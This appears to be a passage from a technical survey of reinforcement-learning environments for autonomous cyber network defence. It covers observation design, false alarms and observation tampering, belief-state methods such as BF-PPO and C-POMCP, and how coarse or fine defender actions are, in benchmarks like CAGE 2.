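CyGIL, an emulated environment from Canada's defence research agency, omits the content of its findings from the observation. The learner in *CyGIL* (Li, Fayad and Taylor, 2021) is the attacker because the first version did not yet support defenders, but the same coding could serve either side.

The observation is a table with one row for each host and one for the whole network. The columns cover items such as user accounts, operating systems, antivirus software and the addresses of other machines. Most entries are 1 if the agent has found the item and 0 if it hasn't, and a few are counts. When the agent discovers another machine's address, an entry changes from 0 to 1 and the address goes into a separate database. If the agent later chooses a command that needs an address, the environment fills it in from the database.

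Li and colleagues hide the values because they are irrelevant to the decision. An agent that learned from exact values might fail on a network where one username or one digit of an address was different. Hiding them also keeps the list of actions manageable. CyGIL's attacker has more than 270 actions for Windows machines and more than 180 for Linux, and there would be many more if the agent had to supply every address and password itself.

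Even so, the number of possible observations grows quickly. If the table has R rows, and Cₙ of its columns can take n different values, the number is

S = (2^C₂ × 3^C₃ × 4^C₄ × …)^R

A network of nine hosts needs a table with ten rows. If the table has ten columns and every entry is 0 or 1, there are (2¹⁰)¹⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰ possible tables, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. If two of the columns hold a count from 0 to 4 instead, there are (2⁸ × 5²)¹⁰, or about 1.2 × 10³⁸, which is about 90 million times as many. This growth is why Li and colleagues want as few columns and as few values per column as possible.

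The number of rows can itself be a magic observation, since a real attacker doesn't know how many hosts a network has. Li and colleagues suggest adding spare rows up to a maximum, or returning only what the last action discovered. The second option makes the observation much smaller, but the agent has to remember everything it found earlier.

In an experiment on a nine-host network, an agent with these observations learned to reach the domain controller, the server that manages everyone's accounts, so the flags were enough for that attack. A defender might need the values more, because two alerts from the same address suggest a single intruder, and a table that records only "address found" cannot show that the addresses match. A flag for "same source as an earlier alert" would show the match without revealing the address.

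### Missed attacks, false alarms and delay

Missed attacks seem to do the least harm, at least when the misses are random. Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*, trained defenders on an emulated network of 100 nodes and 172 links. The defender observed one bit for each node and link, 272 in total, and the simulated detection system had a detection rate of 90 per cent. They report no obvious difference in results at any detection rate of 75 per cent or more.

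One likely reason is that an attacker who must cross several nodes gives the detectors several chances to catch the attack. If each break-in has an independent 25 per cent chance of going unnoticed, three in a row go unnoticed only 1.6 per cent of the time. Real misses are often not independent, because an attack method that one host's detector cannot recognise will probably get past the same detector on the next host. The chance of missing all three then stays near 25 per cent. An environment that decides each miss independently therefore overstates how well weak detectors perform.

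False alarms become more of a problem as the network grows, because every healthy host can raise one. Suppose that in each step the attacker strikes one host, the detector catches 90 per cent of attacks, and 1 per cent of the other hosts raise a false alarm. With 100 hosts, each step produces on average 0.9 genuine alarms and 0.99 false ones, so 48 per cent of alarms are genuine. With 1,010 hosts and the same detector, about 8 per cent of alarms are genuine.

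Whether the defender should respond depends on the rewards. In NetForge RL's ransomware scenario, isolating a compromised host earns 5 points and isolating a healthy one loses 2. Ignoring the penalty for the action itself and any later effects, isolation has a positive expected reward when the probability p of a genuine alarm satisfies 5p − 2(1 − p) > 0, or p > 2/7 (about 29 per cent). With these figures, the defender should isolate a host after every alarm on the network of 100, but wait for more evidence on the network of 1,010.

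NetForge RL adds ordinary logins and other harmless events to the logs at every step. These are easier to spot than real ones would be, because they come from simple templates and an encoder can partly recognise them by their vocabulary. Jankowski also measured how much misleading or late alerts hurt a scripted defender, on tests scored from 0 to 1. The defender reliably contained intrusions that came with a clear signal, but it scored 0.50 when equally severe false alerts surrounded the genuine one and 0.79 when the alerts arrived late. These results come from five runs, and a trained agent might cope better than a scripted one.

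In NetForge RL, the time actions take determines how much logging delay a defender can tolerate. A common exploit takes five ticks (the environment's unit of time), and isolating a host takes one. Neither the exploit nor the scan before it appears in the logs until it has finished, so the scan is the defender's only warning. If the attacker starts the exploit as soon as the scan ends, the defender can still stop it when the scan record arrives up to four ticks late, because the defender wins if both actions finish on the same tick. At five ticks, the exploit has already succeeded. A small increase in delay can therefore have no effect or make prevention impossible, depending on whether the total delay still leaves time to isolate the host.

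### Falsified observations

An attacker who can tamper with the monitoring data can choose the errors that do the most damage. The 2019 study by Han and colleagues mainly considered an attacker who falsifies some readings during training so that the defender learns the wrong responses. The attacker did not know the defender's model and saw only part of the network. In each step, it could make at most two healthy nodes look compromised and at most two compromised nodes look healthy.

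In the most damaging version of the deception, the attacker took over the critical server in almost every experiment. Randomly hiding up to a quarter of compromises from the defender made no obvious difference on the same network, so which errors occur matters far more than how many. An environment with only random noise is therefore a poor test of how a defender would cope with deliberate deception.

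Han and colleagues also tested a countermeasure that looks for readings an attacker may have changed and reverses them before the agent learns from them. It reduced how often the defender lost the server, to less than 30 per cent of experiments on average. When there was no attack, the agent usually still learned the best strategy, but training was considerably slower because the countermeasure had to check every node. The threat mainly concerns agents that learn from a live network or its logs, since an outside attacker would rarely have access to a simulator.

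Later work has made deception part of training. Hicks and colleagues describe FARLAND, an early network-defence environment whose attackers can manipulate the defender's observations as well as break into hosts. Masukawa and colleagues cite an August 2026 study in which small language models, working on their own, found and exploited blind spots in leading reinforcement-learning defenders that had finished training. Deception also affects what to include in an observation, because an attacker may be able to influence each added reading.

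## Choosing actions when the attacker's position is hidden

A defender might have two servers, A and B, and one detector that sounds an alarm without identifying the server. After an alarm, the defender should rebuild A if the attacker holds A, rebuild B if the attacker holds B, and do nothing if the alarm was false. The alarm is the same in all three cases, so the defender cannot tell from it alone which action is right.

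Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the attacker controls server A, a 40 per cent chance that it controls server B and a 20 per cent chance of a false alarm. As in CAGE 2, the defender loses 1 point per step for a server the attacker controls and 1 point for each rebuild. Analysing a server carries no penalty and always shows correctly whether the attacker controls it, but it uses the defender's turn. With ten steps left and no further break-ins, the possible plans compare as follows.

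| Plan | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 8.0 |
| Rebuild A and assume that this solved the problem | 5.0 |
| Rebuild A, then B | 2.4 |
| Analyse A, then B if A is clean, and rebuild only a compromised server | 2.0 |
| Analyse A, rebuild it if compromised, otherwise rebuild B unchecked | 1.8 |
| Rebuild the right server at once (needs full knowledge) | 0.8 |

Spending one turn on analysis saves 0.6 points compared with rebuilding both servers. A second analysis would lose more points than it saves. Once A turns out clean, the chance that the attacker holds B is two thirds, so another turn of delay loses 0.67 points on average and saves only 0.33 in needless rebuilds.

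Suppose the defender suspects a single host. Let p be the probability that the attacker holds it, c the loss for each step that the attacker holds it, and r the loss from a rebuild. Rebuilding at once loses r, while analysing first loses p(c + r) on average, so analysing first is better when p < r/(r + c). With CAGE 2's penalties, the threshold is 50 per cent for an ordinary server, 91 per cent for a workstation, and only 8 per cent for an operational server that the attacker is about to disrupt. The rule leaves out anything else the attacker gains from the extra step.

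### Updating a belief

The 40-40-20 split is a belief state, and Bayes' rule gives the way to compute it. If the defender held belief b, took action a and then received reading o, the new belief is

b′(s′) = η O(o | s′, a) Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum gives the predicted probability of each attacker position before the defender uses the new reading. The factor O then gives more weight to states that make the reading likely, and η rescales the result so the probabilities add up to 1.

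Suppose both servers in the example start clean. The attacker has a 20 per cent chance per step of breaking into each one, but never holds both. The detector goes off in 60 per cent of steps in which the attacker holds a server and in 10 per cent of steps in which it holds neither.

| | Neither | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Chance of an alarm | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
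| Product | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| New belief (product divided by 0.30) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If the defender waits and the next reading is quiet, the same calculation leaves a 77 per cent chance that the attacker holds one of the servers. If the first reading had been quiet, the chance would have been 23 per cent. A policy that receives only the latest reading must respond to both situations in the same way.

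The update takes a lot of computation because it sums over all the old states for each new one. This takes 9 products for three states and |S|² for |S| states. With the 10³⁹ states that Le and Stadler give for CAGE 2, a single update would take 10⁷⁸ products.

Even with a perfect belief, the defender still has to work out what to do. A complete plan specifies a command for every possible sequence of readings. With five commands and two possible readings, there are 5⁷ = 78,125 plans for three steps and 5³¹, or about 5 × 10²¹, for five steps. Algorithms can discard most of these plans, but solving a POMDP exactly is PSPACE-hard in general, and no efficient algorithm is known. PSPACE-hard means at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. In the replica model described earlier, where each replica is either safe or compromised,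 Hammar and colleagues found exact computation impractical beyond two replicas.

### Giving the policy a memory

Practical defenders therefore approximate, and the simplest way is to feed the policy the last k readings. k must be large enough to cover the delay between a clue and its use. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025) uses a maze in which the agent needs a window of L + 2 observations for a corridor of length L. To keep an alarm from 20 steps ago, a CAGE 2 defender would need 21 readings, or 1,092 bits of input, most of them irrelevant. The paper's remedy is to let the agent learn which old observation to discard.

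Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, tested stacking on a small industrial network in which three supervisory hosts control two water tanks. The defender sees only packet counts and can wait, reset a host, reset a tank's process or reset everything. Against all three scripted attackers, PPO tended to do worse with the last four readings than with only the latest. Le and Stadler conclude that the longer history did not add enough information to improve performance.

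Alternatively, the information may have been available but PPO failed to use it. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) reports this failure on a general control problem unrelated to security. A stack of 32 observations contained enough information to estimate the hidden variable, but after ten million steps, agents given the stack scored the same as agents without memory.

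A recurrent network replaces the stack with a fixed set of numbers that it updates at every step from the new reading. The most common type, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), uses learned gates to control how much old content it keeps, so it can in principle retain a clue for any length of time. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025), recurrent agents and agents with a transformer (a network that compares all stored observations with each other) beat agents that saw only the current observation, but trailed agents that received more of the true state. Agents needed 256 parallel copies of the environment to learn one of the benchmark's mazes and 512 to learn another, and a third maze remained unsolved.

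The defenders that Masukawa and colleagues trained inside a learned model of the network also have a recurrent memory. Much like the belief update, the memory predicts the next hidden state from the history, then corrects that prediction with the new reading. The version with a network map needed 3,600 to 15,800 steps to beat the researchers' simple decoy rule. Ordinary PPO needed 2.3 to 3.1 million steps, or had still not beaten the rule after 3.2 million. Most of this difference may come from training inside the learned model rather than from the memory, since the experiment did not vary the memory separately.

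The designer can also decide what the defenders remember. In *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense*, giving the CAGE 4 defenders a record of unhandled alerts raised the reward by 12 per cent. Adding the malicious files that the analyse command finds raised it by a further 42 per cent, so in this test the evidence that defenders had to use turns to collect helped more than a longer memory of alerts they received without acting. The order of the additions may have affected the size of each gain, because evidence from an analysis is much less useful to a defender that forgets it on the next step.

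### Particle filters and BF-PPO

A particle filter approximates the belief with a collection of guesses about the complete state of the network, called particles. If 200 of 500 particles have the attacker on server A, the estimated probability that it is there is 40 per cent. The amount of computation depends on the number of particles instead of the square of the number of states.

Le and Stadler's method for CAGE 2, BF-PPO (belief filter PPO), updates the particles by trial and error:

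1. Pick an old particle at random and set a simulator to that state.
2. Run the defender's last command in the simulator and let the simulated attacker move.
3. Keep the resulting state if the simulated reading matches the real one, and otherwise throw it away.
4. Repeat until the collection is full.

In the two-server example, 30 per cent of simulated first steps produce an alarm, so collecting 500 particles after an alarm takes about 1,670 attempts. Collecting the same number after a reading with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would take half a million.

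A full belief vector would have one entry per state, which is too large an input for the policy network, so BF-PPO draws one particle at random and gives the policy that state as though it were the true one. In the example, the policy would receive "attacker on A" 40 per cent of the time, "attacker on B" 40 per cent and "no attacker" 20 per cent. Across several steps, this spreads the defender's commands over the likely cases. But at any one step, the input is the same whether 40 per cent of the particles match it or all of them do, so the policy has no direct way to analyse a host when the attacker's position is uncertain and rebuild the host when the position is certain.

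Le and Stadler trained BF-PPO with four random seeds against each attacker and compared it with the Cardiff agent, the top entry on the CAGE 2 leaderboard. The Cardiff agent combines PPO with hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one policy chooses which of several others will act. Over 100 steps against B-line, BF-PPO averaged −12.82 and the Cardiff agent averaged −13.76. Against Meander, they averaged −11.56 and −16.6 respectively.

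The spreads overlap in both cases, with standard deviations of 3.07 and 4.25 against B-line and 4.22 and 3.83 against Meander. These are for single episodes, though, and an average over 100 episodes is about ten times more precise. On that basis, the B-line gap is less than two standard errors and could be due to chance, while the Meander gap is nearly nine standard errors. Neither calculation accounts for differences between training runs, which can be estimated only roughly from four seeds.

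The comparison also favours BF-PPO because its policies trained against a known attacker, whereas the Cardiff scores come from a challenge in which the defender is not told which attacker it faces (*Beyond CAGE*, 2022). But Le and Stadler also retrained the Cardiff agent separately for each attacker, and BF-PPO stayed ahead throughout training, although the Cardiff agent was still improving when training stopped.

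In 2025, Hammar and colleagues tested memory more directly by running four learning methods on CAGE 2 with and without a particle filter. All the runs used the B-line attacker and 100 steps. The methods included PPG, a variant of PPO, and DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table.

| Method | Average loss with latest reading only | Average loss with particle filter |
|---|---|---|
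| PPO | 280 | 119 |
| PPG | 338 | 299 |
| DQN | 479 | 462 |
| Cardiff agent | 13.69 | 13.31 |

The filter more than halved PPO's loss but made little difference to the other agents. The Cardiff agent without a filter did far better than PPO with one, so on this task, estimating the attacker's position matters less than the other differences between the two agents.

Oddly, PPO with a particle filter lost 119 points here but only 12.82 in Le and Stadler's experiment, against the same attacker and over the same number of steps. "PPO with a particle filter" is therefore too vague a description to predict a score. Hammar and colleagues report that PPO often settled on poor policies and that they had to restart it with several seeds to find a good one. Differences in how the belief reached the policy may also have contributed.

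For the industrial network, Le and Stadler replace the single sampled state given to the policy with estimated probabilities for every condition of each host and tank, and for every possible last move by the attacker. This takes 34 numbers, compared with 7,500 for the full belief. With 500 particles, the method learned faster and reached lower losses than the versions with one or four stacked readings, and it came close to an idealised defender that sees the whole state. It also did better than a rule that uses the belief to reset any component whose expected loss is too high, which suggests that planning ahead improved on using the estimate alone.

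Giving each host a separate probability of compromise discards the correlations between hosts. If the attacker holds exactly one of servers A and B, with equal chances, each server has a 50 per cent probability of being compromised. The probabilities are the same if there is an even chance that the attacker holds both or neither. Finding A clean implies that B is compromised in the first case and clean in the second, so a defender who receives only the two percentages can't tell which is true of B.

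### Searching ahead with C-POMCP

BF-PPO learns a policy in advance. Hammar and colleagues' 2024 method, C-POMCP (causal partially observable Monte Carlo planning), starts without one and works out each command when it is needed. It draws a possible state from a particle filter, tries a sequence of commands in a simulator and records the total reward. Thousands of such trials build a tree whose branches alternate between commands and readings. At each branching point, the search picks the command with the highest value of

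J̄ + k √(ln N / n)

where J̄ is the command's average reward so far, n is how often the search has tried it, N is the number of visits to that point and k sets the strength of exploration. The second term is large for commands with few trials, so an unlucky first result does not rule a command out. When time runs out, the defender carries out the command with the best average.

The "causal" part is a diagram of which variables affect which others. The attacker's action and the decoys affect who controls a host, the attacker's action and ordinary clients affect the readings, and control of hosts and the state of services determine the reward. Each command forces one or more variables to a new value. Starting a decoy, for example, switches one decoy variable on. Analysing a host makes its reading accurate, but this can affect the reward only through later commands, so the search can drop analysis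 on the last step. The other cuts described earlier, such as skipping decoys that are already running, follow from the same reasoning.

Hammar and colleagues compared C-POMCP with POMCP, the same search without the pruning. Over 100 steps against B-line, C-POMCP scored −25.05 with 0.05 seconds per decision and −13.23 with 5 seconds. POMCP scored −29.51 with 30 seconds per decision, which was worse than C-POMCP's score with 0.05 seconds. Against Meander, with 30 seconds per decision, C-POMCP scored −16.05 and POMCP scored −44.27.

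| Defender (100 steps) | B-line | Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiff agent, leaderboard scores | −13.76 | −16.6 |
| POMCP, 30 seconds per decision | −29.51 | −44.27 |
| C-POMCP, 15 seconds per decision | −12.98 | −15.87 |
| BF-PPO | −12.82 | −11.56 |

Hammar and colleagues prove that C-POMCP converges to an optimal strategy for its model if it has unlimited particles, unlimited search time and exact pruning. They also show that exact pruning is as hard as solving the original POMDP, so the working version approximates it and the guarantee does not strictly apply to that version. C-POMCP is also much slower than a trained policy, taking several seconds to respond instead of about a ten-thousandth of a second.

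The rule of modelling just enough detail to match the best known results has a weakness, because those results change. C-POMCP's model omits the results of the attacker's last scan, which BF-PPO's model includes, and BF-PPO later scored over four points better against Meander. Extending C-POMCP's search from one second to 30 seconds improved its score against Meander by only 0.3 points, so the model, rather than the search, may be limiting its score. But the two methods differ in many other ways, so the missing scan results may not explain the gap.

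### Wrong models and unfamiliar attackers

Both methods need a simulator when making decisions as well as when preparing for them, and the simulator's errors affect the defender's belief at every step. Small errors may do little damage. Suppose the detector in the two-server example gives false alarms 30 per cent of the time instead of the assumed 10. After an alarm, the defender computes an 80 per cent chance of intrusion instead of the correct 57. It still analyses A and, if A is clean, rebuilds B without checking it, for an average loss of 1.57. The best plan, which also checks B, loses 1.43 on average. Rebuilding A and doing nothing more would lose 3.86.

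*Gather or Act?* (2026) found a similar pattern in incident response for cyber-physical systems, where responders choose between gathering more evidence and acting. The experiment trained responders on labels computed from deliberately distorted beliefs. Giving the evidence too much or too little weight, or shifting the prior odds by a factor of about 2.7, did no measurable harm across all decisions. However, one shifted prior did significant harm on a set of stress cases. Labels that committed to a single cause were significantly worse when scored against the belief.

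Larger errors can make these methods fail. BF-PPO's filter keeps simulating until enough readings match, so it would run forever on a reading that its simulator can never produce. C-POMCP prunes the command to rebuild any host it classifies as clean, but the defender needs that command when the classification is wrong. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), on planning with language models, acknowledges that none of its guarantees hold under a badly wrong model and that classical belief-based planners fail in the same way. One remedy is a Bayes-adaptive POMDP, which treats unknown quantities such as the false-alarm rate as part of the hidden state. With three candidate rates, the two-server example would grow from 3 states to 9, and the belief update from 9 products to 81.

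Measuring the model is slow too. For the industrial network, Le and Stadler collected packet counts over 40,000 periods of 30 seconds, which took 14 days. They estimated that measuring every combination of state and command separately would take about 10⁸ periods, or roughly a century, so they assumed that the counts depend only on the attacker's current action. The resulting defender lost more on the emulated network than in simulation, but its loss was still close to that of the defender with full knowledge.

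Hammar and colleagues tested how defenders handle a network change during an episode, using a version of CAGE 2 in which all decoys stop working after step 20. The Cardiff agent's average loss rose to 57.45, or 56.45 with a particle filter, so a better estimate of the attacker's position did not correct its outdated policy. Methods that search ahead at each step did much better, with losses of 37.89 for Hammar and colleagues' method and 38.71 for C-POMCP. Their approach assumes that someone updates the model when the network changes. The test therefore measures how quickly a defender can replan after a known change, and they leave sensitivity to an incorrect model for future work.

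A defender that knows the possible attackers but not which one it faces can treat the attacker's identity as part of the hidden state, as C-POMCP does. Hammar and colleagues report C-POMCP's scores against an attacker chosen at random between B-line and Meander, but at every search time these equal the average of the two separate scores to within rounding. They appear to have been calculated rather than measured, so they do not show how much the uncertainty reduces the defender's performance. A test with randomised network layouts has a similar problem, because C-POMCP's average and spread are identical to those for the fixed layout.

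The winners of the first CAGE challenge used a simpler method, training one policy against each of the two attackers and a third policy to choose between them. *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2026) predicts the CAGE 2 attacker's individual actions from the defender's readings and commands, with high accuracy even when the attacker switches strategy partway through. A defender could use these predictions to update its belief.

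A defender facing an attacker from outside the known set has to learn during operation. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) uses a separate recurrent network to summarise the attacker's recent behaviour from the defender's readings and commands. It trains on real interactions in a testbed instead of a hand-built simulator, and uses them to fit its own model of the computer network. This approach doesn't require specifying the attacker in advance, but the defender may make harmful mistakes in the episodes it learns from.

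A POMDP is no longer an adequate model when the attacker also observes and adapts. Palmer and colleagues say the appropriate model is a partially observable Markov game, in which each side has its own observations, actions and rewards. One attacker on Le and Stadler's industrial network avoids recently reset machines, but it follows a fixed rule that the defender encountered in training. An attacker that studied the defender's policy could change its behaviour in ways that make the defender's belief systematically wrong. Hammar and colleagues list this case as an open problem for their method.

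## How coarse or fine the defender's actions are

Environments differ greatly in how much real work each defender action represents. In the coarsest designs, the defender decides only when to act, while in the finest it would type commands into individual machines. In CAGE 2, restoring a host is a single action. On a real network, this means finding a clean backup, taking the machine offline, reinstalling it, checking it and reconnecting it, with several decisions along the way.

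### Stop or continue

Hammar and Stadler (2021), in *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, reduce network defence to a question of timing. Their network has 31 components, including a gateway that both customers and the attacker use. Every 30 seconds the defender either continues, which does nothing, or stops, which triggers the next measure on a fixed list:

1. Revoke all user certificates, which recovers any accounts the attacker has stolen.
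2. Drop traffic from addresses that the intrusion detection system has flagged.
3. Block all incoming traffic at the gateway, which also cuts off the customers.

The state has three values: no intrusion, intrusion under way, and episode over. An intrusion has a 1 per cent chance of starting at each step, so it starts after 100 steps (50 minutes) on average. The defender sees how many stops it has left and the latest counts of severe alerts, warnings and login attempts. With so few states, the belief state reduces to one number b, the probability that an intrusion is under way.

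Hammar and Stadler could therefore prove what an optimal policy looks like. With l stops left, the defender should stop when b reaches a threshold αₗ, and the thresholds satisfy

α₁ ≥ α₂ ≥ … ≥ α_L

where L is the number of stops at the start. A moderate suspicion is enough to revoke certificates, but blocking the gateway requires the most certainty. (With more than one stop, the proof assumes roughly that higher alert counts always point more strongly to an intrusion.)

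The defender is cautious about the last stop because it ends the episode, and with it the 1 point the defender earns for every step of service. Blocking the gateway when there is no intrusion therefore loses about 100 points of future service on average, while tolerating an intrusion loses only 2.3 points per step when L is 3.

An agent given the form of the policy has very little left to learn. Hammar and Stadler's algorithm, T-SPSA, adjusts only the L thresholds, which here means learning three numbers, compared with 16,977 for the small CAGE 2 network described earlier. It shifts all the thresholds at random, runs one episode with the shifted values and one with the opposite shift, and moves towards whichever did better. On this task, T-SPSA outperformed the leading general-purpose algorithms they tried.

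The model is simple partly because the defender never has to face the hard question of whether its first measure was enough. It takes one stop to end an intrusion by a novice who guesses passwords, two for an experienced attacker, and three for an expert who exploits software flaws. The defender has exactly as many stops as it needs, and the intrusion continues unchanged until the defender uses the last one.

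### One command per host

In CAGE 2, the defender also chooses where to act and, within limits, how. Kiely and colleagues sort the defender's commands into reconnaissance, deception and restoration. The choice between the two restorative commands, "remove" and "restore", depends on timing, because the attacker's escalation to root access always succeeds unless the defender removes the attacker first.

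Designers at this level differ over what counts as one action. The defender that Han and colleagues trained in 2019 could isolate and patch a node in a single action, reconnect a node, move the critical server to another machine, or do nothing. Combining isolation with patching saves a step and ensures that every isolated node is also patched, but the agent can't isolate a machine and leave its software untouched for investigators.

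*The Cyber Security Learning Environment (CSLE)* (2026) includes a model in which the defender makes a choice for every node at every step. A defensive action evicts the attacker from the node and makes the attacker lose track of it. It can also move the node to another network zone, which may take the node out of service. The defender can therefore rearrange the network during an intrusion, which CAGE 2 doesn't allow, but each of its actions combines the choices for all the nodes.

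### Firewall rules

A host command affects everything on a machine, while a firewall rule can block only one kind of traffic between two machines. PrimAITE, a simulator QinetiQ built for a British government research programme, supports both. *Using Quantum Solved Deep Boltzmann Machines to Increase the Data Efficiency* (2024) used it to train a PPO defender whose actions include repairing a damaged machine and creating a firewall rule.

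Palmer and colleagues define a firewall action as specifying the five rule fields described earlier and whether to create a rule, delete one or do nothing. They also suggest adding a start and end time, so that a defender could close a connection for an hour during an investigation without remembering to reopen it.

Early releases of PrimAITE had a setting that determined which kinds of action the agent could take. NODE gave it commands on machines and their services, ACL (access control list) gave it firewall rules, and ANY gave it both. Only an ANY agent could block an attacker's connection and then repair the machine, because NODE agents could not block individual connections and ACL agents could not repair machines.

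No published work seems to compare the three settings. A flat list with both kinds of action would contain far more firewall actions than host commands. In the earlier example of 13 hosts, the agent could create or delete each of 9,360 possible rules. Adding CAGE 2's 41 actions without decoys makes 18,761 entries. An agent choosing at random would pick one of the 41 about once in 460 steps, so it would rarely find out what repairing a machine achieves. Choosing the kind of action first and the details afterwards avoids this problem.

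### Shell commands

A human administrator can go further and type commands on the machine itself, for instance to list its running programs, end one of them or lock an account. No environment could list every possible command as a separate action, because there are about 4 × 10³⁹ strings of 20 printable characters. Nearly all of these strings are meaningless as commands, but a few would do serious damage.

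Hammar and Stadler's stops are also shell commands. When the defender stops on their emulated network, the system runs an ordinary Linux command that revokes a certificate or changes the firewall. The designers wrote the commands in advance, and the agent only decides when to run them. The attacker in CyGIL, the Canadian environment described earlier, has an intermediate level of control. It chooses from hundreds of prepared commands, and the environment fills in addresses and passwords.

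### One incident at four levels

Suppose an attacker has used a stolen staff account to take over a company's web server and left a program there that maintains its access. The attacker is now trying to log in from the web server to the database server using SSH, a remote-login protocol, on port 22. The website also needs the database, but connects to it on port 5432.

| Level | What the defender could do | What it could not do |
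|---|---|---|
| Stop or continue | Revoke the stolen account's certificate along with everyone else's; later, cut off all outside traffic | Act on the web server alone, or block the gateway first |
| One command per host | Inspect the web server, then rebuild it | Keep the website running during the rebuild, or lock the stolen account |
| Firewall rules | Block port 22 between the two servers and leave port 5432 open | Delete the attacker's program, or stop an attack through port 5432 |
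| Shell commands | End the attacker's program, save a copy for investigators and lock the one account | Little, apart from what its own permissions forbid; but a mistyped command could take down the database |

The firewall rule does the least damage to the business here, but it only contains the attacker. Rebuilding the server removes the attacker's program, but the attacker still has the password and can come back. A good response would combine measures from several levels, as an experienced responder probably would.

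### The granularity-capability trade-off

Hicks and colleagues call the choice of how detailed to make actions the "granularity-capability trade-off". Fine actions make large action sets and slow down learning, while coarse ones can remove important decisions and break the link between cause and effect. For example, if a single "evict the attacker" command always worked, the agent would learn that eviction ends an incident, even when the attacker still has a valid password.

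Microsoft's CyberBattleSim, a simulator originally made for training attackers, omits some of the defender's decisions. Palmer and colleagues report that its defender can shut down or restart a compromised service but cannot patch it. Researchers who trained defenders in CyberBattleSim warned that this limits the practical use of what the agents learn. Even an agent that learns to restart a vulnerable service very efficiently cannot remove the vulnerability.

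The workshop's advice is to start with a minimum viable problem, the smallest version that keeps the core decisions and their causes, and then add detail in steps. The right level of detail depends partly on the agent's job, since an agent that assists a firewall administrator needs port-level detail and one that advises a manager during an incident may not. Hicks and colleagues also recommend checking actions against operational practice and against what happens in a faithful emulation.

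The *Blue Team Action Catalogue* for NetForge RL matches simulated commands to real security products. For its command to isolate a host, for example, it lists Microsoft and Cisco products that provide the same function. This shows that real defenders can isolate a host, but not that the simulated command has the same effects, takes as long or fails as often as the real one.

Adding detail in steps also makes it much easier to tell what helped. If a designer adds one action and keeps everything else fixed, any change in the results is due to that action.

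### Adding patch and isolate to CAGE 2

Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, gave the CAGE 2 defender three commands that human operators have:

- **Patch** makes attacks on a host more likely to fail. Each host has a patch score between 0 and 1, which is the probability that an exploit or escalation fails. The score starts at 0, rises by 0.3 with each patch and falls by 0.35 with each such attack.
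- **Isolate** cuts a host off from the network, so attacks to or from it fail. The defender pays a penalty of 0.2 for a user host, 0.4 for an enterprise host and 0.5 for an operational host.
- **Unisolate** reconnects the host. An attacker who was on it before is still there, unless the defender has removed the attacker or rebuilt the host in the meantime.

The isolation command models an important causal detail correctly, since disconnecting a machine does not clean it. The patch command is less convincing because each attack cancels one patch, whereas a real patch does not wear off when someone attacks the machine. By the rules above, three patches in a row raise the score to 0.9, and an attacker who keeps trying then needs only about 1.5 extra attempts on average to break in. CAGE 2's decoys give far stronger protection because exploits against them always fail.

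Tholl and colleagues removed the decoys and the monitor command, which already runs automatically after every step. They argue that decoys belong in a dedicated environment set up beforehand, not among a defender's responses. Even with the realistic options the experiment added, the new set has only six commands, or 78 actions on 13 hosts, compared with 145 actions in the original.

The observations also changed, from four bits per host to four numbers per host: activity (0 for none, 0.3 for a scan, 1 for an exploit), level of compromise, patch score and whether the host is isolated. Counts of isolated and compromised hosts bring the total to 54 numbers.

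The defender can learn more from the patch score than it should. Attacks lower the score, so a defender that sees it drop from 0.3 to 0 knows that someone has just attacked that host, even if the detection system missed it. The defender can also detect escalation from the score, whereas the original defender has to analyse the host to see it. This is a "magic" observation of the kind the workshop complained about, and an agent could patch hosts just so that it can detect every later attack on them.

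The rewards changed as well. CAGE 2 gives only penalties, and Tholl and colleagues wanted a clearer contrast between good and bad actions, so they rescaled each reward r to

r′ = 5 × (r + 13.1)/13.1 − 2.5

A step without penalties now earns 2.5 points, and a loss of 13.1, the worst recorded in 100,000 steps of random play, becomes −2.5. When episodes have a fixed length, this rescaling does not change which policy is best, because it multiplies every reward by the same positive factor and adds the same constant at each step. It can affect how well a particular algorithm learns.

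To choose an algorithm, they tried 486 combinations of settings for DQN and 162 for PPO, running each combination five times for 150 episodes. The best DQN agent scored −107.74 and the best PPO agent −48.48. These figures must use the original reward scale, because a 32-step episode could not total less than −80 on the new one. PPO was clearly better after this short training of about 4,800 steps. Both results are poor by CAGE 2 standards, since the Cardiff agent lost only 13.76 points against B-line in episodes three times as long.

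Tholl and colleagues then tuned PPO further and trained it ten times each in the original and modified environments. It reached roughly equally good policies in both. This supports their main claim that an agent can still learn in the modified environment, but it does not show that patching or isolating hosts improves defence, because the commands, observations and rewards all changed at once and the decoys were removed. To find out whether isolation helps, one would train agents with and without that command and count the hosts the attacker takes over in each case.

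Checking which hosts the agents isolate would also be useful. The published rules don't exempt User0, the attacker's permanent foothold, so an agent might learn to disconnect it immediately and trap the attacker there. The agent would then score well in this scenario but learn very little about defending other networks.

### A cleaner test with decoys

In *Less is more?*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) did change one action at a time. Their defenders protected the Yawning Titan lines described earlier against an attacker that attacks in 90 per cent of steps and always succeeds. One group of defenders could scan the network or restore a node, and another could also place decoys. Each figure below is the average number of infected nodes per step on the 50-node network, over 25 training runs, including infections that the defender cleaned up before the step ended.

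| Reward | Who moves first | Without decoys | With decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 if no node is infected | Attacker | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| +1 if no node is infected | Defender | 12.68 | 1.36 |
| −1 for each infected node | Attacker | 7.68 | 12.53 |
| −1 for each infected node | Defender | 8.30 | 8.42 |

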